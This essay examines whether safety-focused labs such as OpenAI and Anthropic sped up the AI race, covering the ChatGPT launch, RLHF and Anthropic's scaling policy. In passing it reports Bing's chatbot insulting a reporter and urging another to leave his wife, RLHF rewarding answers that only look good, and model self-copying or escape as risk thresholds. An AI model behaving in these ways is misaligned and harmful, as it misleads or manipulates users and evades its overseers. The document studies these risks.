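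OpenAI left the promise out of its principles shortly before the circumstances it was written for began to look plausible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that by September 2026, less than six months after the omission, OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. The promise probably did not make the race worse. But it gave OpenAI a reply to people who worried about adding a competitor, and the company no longer offers that reply.

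### The added-competitor argument

The case against founding a safety-minded lab has four premises, some better supported than others. The first is that the new lab adds a competitor. The second is that it draws in money and talent that would not otherwise have gone into frontier AI. The third is that existing labs respond by speeding up. The fourth is that safety research does not speed up as much, so the world reaches dangerous systems less prepared than it would have been.

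**A new lab adds a competitor.** OpenAI clearly did, since it brought together people from several places to compete with DeepMind. Anthropic's case is more complicated because it began as a split from an existing lab. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two*, a question on the forum LessWrong, describes the worry that former colleagues will race each other and neglect safety. It also lists counterarguments. Two half-sized labs may get less done than one. Competition may favour straightforward scaling over the chance discovery of a new approach, and it may lead labs to stop publishing their methods, which would slow everyone else down.

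A more serious objection is that the founders might have built the same things elsewhere. Before leaving OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the model behind ChatGPT. In a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. If the group had stayed, it would presumably have kept training larger models. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might therefore have been stronger and had fewer rivals, and it is hard to say whether it would have moved faster or slower.

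People in the safety movement disagree about whether founding a new lab makes AI safer. Some now think founding OpenAI was a mistake but founding Anthropic was right, because a race was already under way by 2021 and one more lab made less difference. Others answer that two companies can agree to slow down more easily than three, and that with fewer rivals, each company has more reason to be careful because it has a better chance of winning.

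**A new lab draws in money and talent.** OpenAI's founders tried to attract both. Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment instead of $100 million, to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". OpenAI had offered its founding staff $175,000 a year, and it raised every offer by $100,000 the day after the launch. Two months later Musk wanted to offer even more, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

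In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Much of that money would probably have gone to other AI companies if Anthropic had not existed, because investors had plenty to choose from. The much smaller sums Anthropic raised at the start are more likely to have been new money for AI, because some came from wealthy people in the safety movement who might never have backed an ordinary AI company.

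The evidence on talent is also mixed. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Those engineers already worked at the frontier, so hiring them didn't increase the number of engineers working there. But Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many of them might have refused to work at a lab without Anthropic's reputation.

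**Rivals speed up.** On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers". This quick reaction shows only that DeepMind wanted to keep people away from a competitor. The emails are better evidence that OpenAI itself hurried. In February 2016, two months after the launch, Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. He thought DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% in two or three years, and he preferred to overestimate competitors. Nothing of the kind had happened by 2019, but overestimating DeepMind made haste seem responsible, as fear of a German bomb had for Rotblat.

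Hao's account suggests that rivals responded more to what OpenAI produced than to its existence. DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3, while senior managers at Google and Meta held back until ChatGPT came out. Competition was not the only cause at DeepMind, since Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had moved there from OpenAI in 2019, circulated a memo arguing for the same approach. A lab that released nothing, as Safe Superintelligence promised, would give rivals less to respond to, though it would still compete with them for staff and chips.

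By the time Anthropic reached the frontier, its rivals had many other reasons to hurry. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If a government insists on speed, removing one company may not change much.

Some defenders of the labs accept that they sped up AI development but deny that this was harmful. They argue that because chips keep improving, if everyone had waited to build large language models, someone could later have scaled them up much more abruptly, leaving less time to study the systems in between. Critics reply that the boom also led chipmakers to invest and produce more. If so, early scaling created much more spare computing power than it used up.

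**Safety work does not keep pace.** This premise has the best evidence, much of it from inside the labs. In September 2026 Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Los Angeles Times reported that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI (*Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026).

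This shows a gap between capability and safety, but not that the safety-minded labs caused it. Without Anthropic, capabilities might have advanced a little more slowly and safety research a lot more slowly. Hubinger was worried about much more capable successors to today's models, which he considered low risk, as The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* notes. There may still be time for safety research to catch up.

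### The charge against the founders

Some critics think the debate over Anthropic's founding in 2021 starts too late, because the worst of the damage had already happened at OpenAI. They call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, people who pushed AI forward while saying their work would make it safer. Four of the seven founders helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how a language model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. Anyone with enough money could use the paper as a guide to building stronger models. The group had hoped to build the strongest models first and hold them back while making them safe, but OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3.

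If these critics are right, founding Anthropic did less harm than it seems, because the same people had already started the race from inside another company. The critics themselves don't draw this conclusion, because they think Anthropic went on to remove more of the obstacles to rapid development and its reputation made it harder for the safety movement to oppose scaling.

One reply is that although GPT-3 sped up the field with no direct benefit to safety, the alternative was worse. Companies indifferent to the danger would eventually have scaled up language models, and nobody at the frontier would have been working on the risk. Another reply is that a researcher who joins a frontier lab speeds it up very little and may make it much safer.

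The two sides disagree most about whether practical safety work on current models can succeed. The founders gave up some time to have careful people at the frontier, which is worthwhile if such work can succeed but achieves very little otherwise. Critics who think it can't succeed doubt that anyone can control a fully autonomous, self-modifying system over the long run, so even a large improvement in one company's safety practices would not change their minds.

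### The race to the top

Dario Amodei answered the critics in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 30 November 2026. He argues that Anthropic could make AI less risky across the whole industry than it would be if the company did not exist, which is the counterfactual claim that critics deny. He says the race to the top relies on example and market pressure, not on rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

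Much of the pressure on other companies comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt and risk analyses meant to help the public supervise the industry.

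Amodei admits to "a real tension" in that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. These two admissions weaken the case for leading. To justify being first, Anthropic has to show that the extra influence it gains over rivals' safety practices outweighs the extra speed it causes. Amodei estimates neither, and says only that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall and that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

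Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint more sharply in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. This is hardly worthwhile if the "top" in the race to the top is still far from safe, as Mowshowitz believes, and especially if a company can run that race from second place. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment mechanism but suspects that candidates' stated reasons are a noisy signal. Candidates at Anthropic know they need to fit its culture, so they may say a safety practice drew them there even if it didn't, and rivals will then overestimate how much recruits care about such practices.

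If recruitment drives the race to the top, the race should have the most influence on companies that lose candidates to Anthropic and little on the rest. The evidence fits this fairly well. OpenAI, which loses many engineers to Anthropic, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 that it was giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. Anthropic had committed to something similar weeks earlier. The safety frameworks that spread in 2023 followed the same pattern.

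The effect is hard to find among more distant companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic came top with a C+ and OpenAI received a C, but both got only a D+ for existential safety. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it is a demanding judge. Mistral also rejects the standard. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open models, and that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everybody. A race to the top can do little to influence a company that disagrees about what counts as safe.

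### From following to leading

Anthropic's early statements suggested that it would try not to push the frontier forward. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it generally kept its capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

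The text covered only publishing and demonstrations and did not rule out building the strongest model, though many supporters understood it as a promise to stay slightly behind. A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available, at a cost of about a billion dollars.

By November 2026 Anthropic was openly in the lead. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic's prospectus described to investors a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic, which in 2023 had not wanted to speed up the field, was now presenting its own acceleration as a competitive advantage.

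Amodei says Anthropic is holding back. On the day of the listing, he compared AI's new pace to a car that can go 200 miles an hour when its driver is used to 60, and said that Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90. That is still 50% faster than the driver is used to. The November essay announced more concrete steps. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to alignment and security work. Anthropic also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor, and will itself try a 14-day wait.

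### The safety movement's break with Anthropic

Until 2026, Anthropic could count on the people who worried most about AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February of that year and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

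Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. Coxon had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of this. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

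Coxon feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. eWeek reports that Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners at the time. Coxon, who had worked at two of the competitors, was making the added-competitor argument, which does not assume that anyone at Anthropic is insincere.

The day before Anthropic's listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants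 AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos has campaigned to speed it up. People with such different aims can't all have the same objection, and some signatories run AI companies themselves, so the statement is better evidence that Anthropic has lost trust than that founding it was a mistake.

On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Coxon spoke at the protest. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had set out to show that AI could be built carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision.

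The protesters wanted stricter safety measures, but their protest could still damage Anthropic's strategy. The race to the top relies on recruits who choose Anthropic because it is responsible and then tell its rivals that this is why. If the most safety-minded candidates start avoiding the company, its rivals will hear this less often, while Anthropic's lead continues to speed up the field.

### Evidence that would settle the counterfactual

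The court case between Musk and OpenAI made one side of the 2015 founding public. DeepMind's budgets and hiring plans from the same months would be at least as useful. The acceleration argument would be stronger if DeepMind enlarged its plans soon after OpenAI's launch and gave OpenAI as the reason, and much weaker if the same plans were already in place that autumn. For Anthropic, the equivalent evidence is OpenAI's internal schedule since 2021, especially any launch or training run that OpenAI brought forward because of Claude.

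The claim about talent would be easier to test. Anthropic must know which candidates it almost hired in its first two years. If most of them went to other frontier labs, Anthropic was mainly hiring people who would have built frontier AI anyway. If most went into academic safety research or left the field, it was drawing new people into the race. Rivals' recruiters could test the claim about a race to the top by checking whether candidates gave their explanations before or after the rivals adopted Anthropic's practices.

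Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of whether its speed makes competitors hurry. If OpenAI and Google relax their schedules while Anthropic waits, its speed was probably one reason they were hurrying. If they keep to their schedules, either they are hurrying for other reasons or six weeks is too short for them to notice.

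## Releasing a model early for safety's sake: the ChatGPT launch

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. Google's leaders declared an emergency within weeks, and by the following March both Microsoft and Google had released their own chatbots. Critics often blame the launch for starting the AI race. OpenAI defends the launch as part of a safety policy called iterative deployment, under which the company releases successive models early so that it and society can learn from their use.

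### The case for releasing early

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, is the fullest early statement of the policy. It argues that a gradual transition to powerful AI is better than a sudden one, because people can try each system and work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low", and governments have time to write rules. OpenAI thought that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it expected to learn more from real use than from planning without it. It also wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with a system far more powerful than anything people had used before.

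The argument for early release depends on how AI progresses. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a later restatement of the argument, the company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. It therefore treated weak systems with great caution, and held back its GPT-2 model in 2019. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with lessons from each carrying over to the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls the ChatGPT launch a Rorschach test because people who expected a jump thought it was harmful, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

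But someone can expect steady progress and still object to the launch, because a release that makes rivals hurry leaves less time to learn from each step. OpenAI accepted this in principle in February 2023, two months after Google's emergency began. It said it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of releasing models, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. It did not say what evidence would persuade it that this had happened.

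Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's account of its own history. He considers the release of GPT-2 already iterative because OpenAI put out a smaller version first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If so, a developer can learn step by step without offering each new system to the whole public at once. Sutskever seems to have wanted something similar while he was still at OpenAI. Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies* quotes him calling it "highly desirable" for companies to agree on some process for slower releases of models with unprecedented abilities.

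### A low-key research preview

OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the company announced it with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman, and called it a "low-key research preview". Liam Fedus, who later led part of OpenAI's training work, recalled that it "couldn't even do arithmetic". Staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to reporting that Willison (2023) reproduces. A million people used it in the first five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, faster growth than any consumer app before it.

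OpenAI announced ChatGPT as the latest step in its iterative deployment, so safety was among the reasons it gave at the time. Safety probably did not determine the launch date, however. Reporters later heard that rumours of an unreleased chatbot at Anthropic had hastened the launch. Many OpenAI employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. That would be odd if the main purpose of the release was to study failures, although it is easier to understand if OpenAI thought it was putting a friendlier interface on technology that developers could already use.

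That technology had improved a good deal since GPT-3 in 2020, but most people had not noticed. The launch was therefore a large shock to the public despite being a small technical step, which is close to the opposite of what iterative deployment promises. A defender of the policy could reply that the shock shows what happens when companies keep good models from the public for too long. If the public had been using chatbots since 2020, ChatGPT would have surprised fewer people, both at Google and elsewhere.

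### How Google and Microsoft reacted

Google reacted quickly. On 22 December, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google regarded generative AI as a "code red" threat to its search business. The following month, Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reported that Google had asked its founders for help. A company presentation described a fast-track review, the Green Lane, which pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. In it, Google also said that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it took.

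Neuron Makers reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and that Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the next day. Google first released Bard to a small group of testers, then opened it to the public in March.

The claim that ChatGPT caused all this is partly an inference from timing. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says that the launch "probably pushed others to deployment", and that hedge is warranted. Google's internal decisions support the inference, but the evidence for Microsoft is weaker. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reports that two Google reviewers tried to stop Bard in March 2023, and that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had raised similar concerns about a planned chatbot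 ten months earlier. That puts Microsoft's plan in about May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. The new Bing also ran on GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet announced. Microsoft would probably have launched something like it in 2023 anyway, though ChatGPT's popularity may have affected the date.

### What the hurry did to Google's standards

The best evidence that the hurry lowered safety standards is a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers, which Insurance Journal carries in full as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for its AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Google scores products on readiness for release. Gennai said child safety still had to reach 100%, but on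 "fairness", meaning the reduction of bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

Employees who tested Bard before its release found that it gave dangerous advice. One wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane would often lead to a crash, and another that its scuba diving answers could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee asked the company not to launch Bard, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. The following month, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of the team concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that others shared in the decision. By Gennai's account, senior leaders received the reviewers' list of risks, with Gennai's additions, and approved a limited "experimental" launch with more safeguards and disclaimers.

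Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors. Their view has a little outside support. Fortune (2023) tried Bard that March and found it tamer than Bing's chatbot, which had compared one reporter to Hitler and urged another to leave his wife.

Google's safety culture was also in trouble before ChatGPT. The company had pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, by early 2021, and reviews of many products were voluntary. But Google was reluctant to release AI products in 2022, and ChatGPT weakened that reluctance within a month of its launch. Before then, engineers sometimes struggled to get access to the company's best models, and employees often cited its public commitment to ethics when explaining why products were late.

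So the launch very probably led a rival to accept more risk. It is less clear how much this matters to OpenAI's stated aim, because bad diving advice is very different from the accidents with very powerful AI that iterative deployment is meant to prevent. It would make those accidents more likely only if it formed a habit, since a company that gets used to overruling its reviewers when a competitor is ahead may do so again when its models can do more damage.

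### Whether a similar launch was coming anyway

Google had a chatbot of comparable quality. In early 2023 The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* compared ChatGPT with LaMDA, the Google model behind Bard, and neither was clearly better. LaMDA answered more maths questions correctly (five to three), and ChatGPT did better on questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test (nine to seven).

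In October 2025 Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He added that the chatbot still had many problems and that releasing it at the time would have carried a lot of risk. Bard opened to the public roughly a few months after November 2022, so if his estimate is right, ChatGPT barely changed the date. That is hard to reconcile with the code red and the overruled evaluation. Google would more likely have taken somewhat longer, and as its chief executive, Pichai has an obvious reason to say that it was nearly ready.

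Pichai also said that Google had since sped up its AI plans, started the Gemini series of models and combined its two main research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. These decisions may matter more than the timing of Bard's release, because they affect how fast the frontier advances, whereas Bard mostly gave the public access to an existing model. They would be strong evidence of acceleration if Google made them because of ChatGPT, but Pichai did not say when Google would have made them without ChatGPT.

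Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, debated the size of the effect with a critic on an online forum in early 2023. The critic thought ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano at first found unreasonable. He argued that the launch had such an impact because people greatly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized their mistake soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

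The two came closer to agreeing once the critic explained that total investment in AI, broadly defined, was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that without the launch, powerful AI would have arrived about one to four weeks later. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, reasoning that money drawn in by ChatGPT was more likely than most AI spending to go towards AGI, and that there was some chance the launch had transformed the race. Both estimates were guesses, made before the much larger investments that followed. Even the higher one is only about four months, which seems less than people usually mean when they say that ChatGPT started the race.

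The critic was more worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race, because they seemed less careful than the independent labs and their size could make AI harder to regulate. Another participant thought their size could make regulation easier, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

Three years after the launch, OpenAI was the one reacting to Google. Goldman (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own over Google's Gemini 3 and promised staff a new reasoning model the following week. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, published the previous month, says that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race" in which the lead had since changed hands many times. Altman's code red confirms that a rival's release can make a frontier company hurry, but it doesn't establish that the companies would not have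 raced if OpenAI had waited in 2022.

### Claude's delay

In a February 2026 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *People by WTF* (2026), Dario Amodei said Anthropic had held back the first Claude in 2022 because it feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic considered the race under way and felt free to compete. It released Claude in March 2023, as NDTV notes. Amodei thinks the world "probably gained a few months" from the delay, and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

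At least three companies had capable chatbots in 2022. Google and Anthropic held theirs back, partly out of caution, but OpenAI's decision to release determined the outcome for all of them, as in the unilateralist's curse. If OpenAI misjudged, though, it probably misjudged the size of the reaction. Even the highest guess in the staff's betting pool was too low by a factor of at least ten.

CSET used Claude's delay as an example in *Decoding Intentions*, its October 2023 report on costly signals. The report says that by waiting until someone else had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to cause. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote the report, and Altman reportedly objected to its comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before the board tried to remove him.

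A signal of this kind is credible because an insincere company would lose more than it gained by sending it. Any company that delays a release loses customers, but one that really fears a race gets something it wants in return, while one that talks about safety only to attract customers gets nothing. Observers who see the delay therefore have some reason to think the company's fear is sincere.

CSET distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs up front, for example by building expensive testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which it keeps paying over time. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it pays up front but may recover later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret. CSET classed Claude's delay as an instalment cost, because each further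 month off the market was another month in which Anthropic could not win users or sell a product.

The delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei's account suggests, because its strength depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose when it decided to wait. In 2022 almost nobody knew how valuable a chatbot would be. If people at OpenAI thought 100,000 users was an optimistic forecast, Anthropic may not have expected to lose much. A delay can also mean that the product isn't ready. Still, Amodei says that Anthropic could see how powerful the models were, and Anthropic, a start-up that needed investors, did give up a chance to impress them.

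The delay also did little to reassure rivals while it lasted. Anthropic explained its caution publicly only in March 2023, when it was already releasing Claude. If the reports about OpenAI's timing are right, OpenAI had before then heard a rumour that a competitor had built a chatbot, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding a product back for safety or about to launch it. One forum commenter went further and guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. In that case, Anthropic's restraint gained less time than it hoped, and a public promise to wait, which OpenAI could have weighed against the rumour, might have gained more.

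### What the launch did for safety

Defenders of the launch say that it made the public pay attention to AI, which led governments to act. Britain held the first global AI safety summit in November 2023, less than a year after the launch. At a later summit, 16 leading AI companies signed safety commitments that OpenAI says its own safety framework helped inspire. California later passed SB 53, a disclosure law for large developers. All of this probably would not have happened so soon if language models had remained a tool for programmers.

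But if another company would have released a similar chatbot within months, the public would also have started paying attention to AI within months. Anyone who defends the launch by saying that the race was coming anyway can't also give ChatGPT full credit for the summits, and critics who blame it for the race should give it some credit for them. Both sides should compare the safety work that earlier public attention made possible with the time lost because the race started earlier.

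Amodei, whose company waited, is disappointed with what the awakening achieved. In the same interview, he said that the public still had not recognised the risks and that governments had not acted to address them. Technical work had gone slightly better than he expected, and society's response slightly worse. This is a problem for iterative deployment, which relies on society using the time that early releases provide. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes a similar point about cars, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seatbelts. Those systems took decades to develop, and a race between carmakers to release a new engine every few months would not have helped societies build them.

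OpenAI also argued in February 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is a good reason to build such models but a weaker one to release them. Anthropic studied Claude for months without selling it, and Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says the company gave some outside researchers access from 2022, before the commercial release. A public release adds millions of users, some of them trying to cause trouble, who will find failures that a few hundred researchers miss. Reporters discovered Bing's hostile responses within weeks of its launch, although Microsoft's staff had been worrying about the chatbot since the previous spring.

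### Training on human feedback

Critics make a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Safety researchers developed much of RLHF as a step towards controlling more powerful systems. The critics say that it removed an obstacle to selling language models, and so helped to start the race that safety researchers feared.

In its initial training, a language model learns to predict which words come next in a text. That does not make it helpful, since a likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers would like to reward the model for good answers, but, as *Compendium of problems with RLHF* explains, nobody can write the reward function by hand. RLHF lets the developers learn it from people's choices:

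1. Developers usually begin by training the model on good answers that people have written, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

2. The model then writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the ones they prefer.

3. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73%.

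4. The language model practises on many more questions, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty if the model drifts too far from where it started, because it could otherwise learn strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

A known weakness of the method is that it rewards answers that look good to people, even when they are not good. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, saw it as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could attempt harder ones. For example, he hoped to have AI systems help people judge work they could not check alone. Christiano had considered testing the method first with simulated human judgements, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real ones from the start.

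In early 2023 Christiano considered whether this work had done more harm than good, and concluded that it had been worthwhile. He thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time, because training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would certainly have developed it as it became more profitable. Like other defenders of early scaling, he also thought delay would make later progress more abrupt, since people underestimate models that are hard to use. He guessed roughly that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

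The critic who debated the ChatGPT launch with Christiano disagreed, and thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. No other capabilities-focused lab had built its own version, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model and a free, simple interface, and that a version trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

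After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, one commenter guessed from its behaviour that it had been trained without RLHF, and the critic took its outbursts as evidence that companies could not sell chatbots without the technique. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The most useful suggestion was that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent its worst ones. Companies worry about embarrassment when they decide whether to release a product, so a technique that adds little to a model's abilities could still bring its launch forward. Almost any method that makes models behave better could have this effect.

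Christiano thought RLHF was both inevitable and worth developing early, which weakens his defence. If somebody would have developed it anyway, his work brought forward its commercial use as well as its benefits to research. The early start was worthwhile only if researchers used the extra time well, and he conceded that they had used it less well than he hoped. He had expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start working on fairly small models, but was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of that follow-up work did not succeed with GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on approaches that worked at a smaller scale.

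## Promises to pause, and the exit clauses that follow

OpenAI did not say what evidence of a race would make it change its plans. Anthropic tried to specify in advance what would make it pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would need, and promised a pause if the safeguards fell behind. Other companies adopted similar policies without the full promise, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise in February 2026.

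### How the 2023 promise worked

Anthropic loosely modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A chess program would be at AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1), because it plainly can't cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic put its own models of the time at ASL-2. They could sometimes give information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't, but too unreliably to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks designed to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own.

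Each level had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed the containment measures before it could train or store a model at that level, because someone might steal the model or it might escape. It needed the deployment measures before anyone could use the model, even inside the company. At ASL-3, containment required security that criminals were unlikely to defeat and a government could defeat only at significant expense. Deployment required, among other things, that experts had tried hard to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe and had failed.

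Under these rules, if tests during training showed a model approaching ASL-3 before the required security was ready, Anthropic would have to stop training until it was. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires" such a pause, and the policy explicitly committed the company to "pause the scaling". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting "unilaterally".

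Anthropic also closed a loophole. It might lower a model's level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, but not because other companies' language models were already dangerous. It explained in a footnote that lowering levels for that second reason could lead to a "race to the bottom".

The policy affected at least one release. In February 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He still held the release for nearly a week, until tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared. That was a short delay, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have accepted one of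 six months.

### What other companies copied

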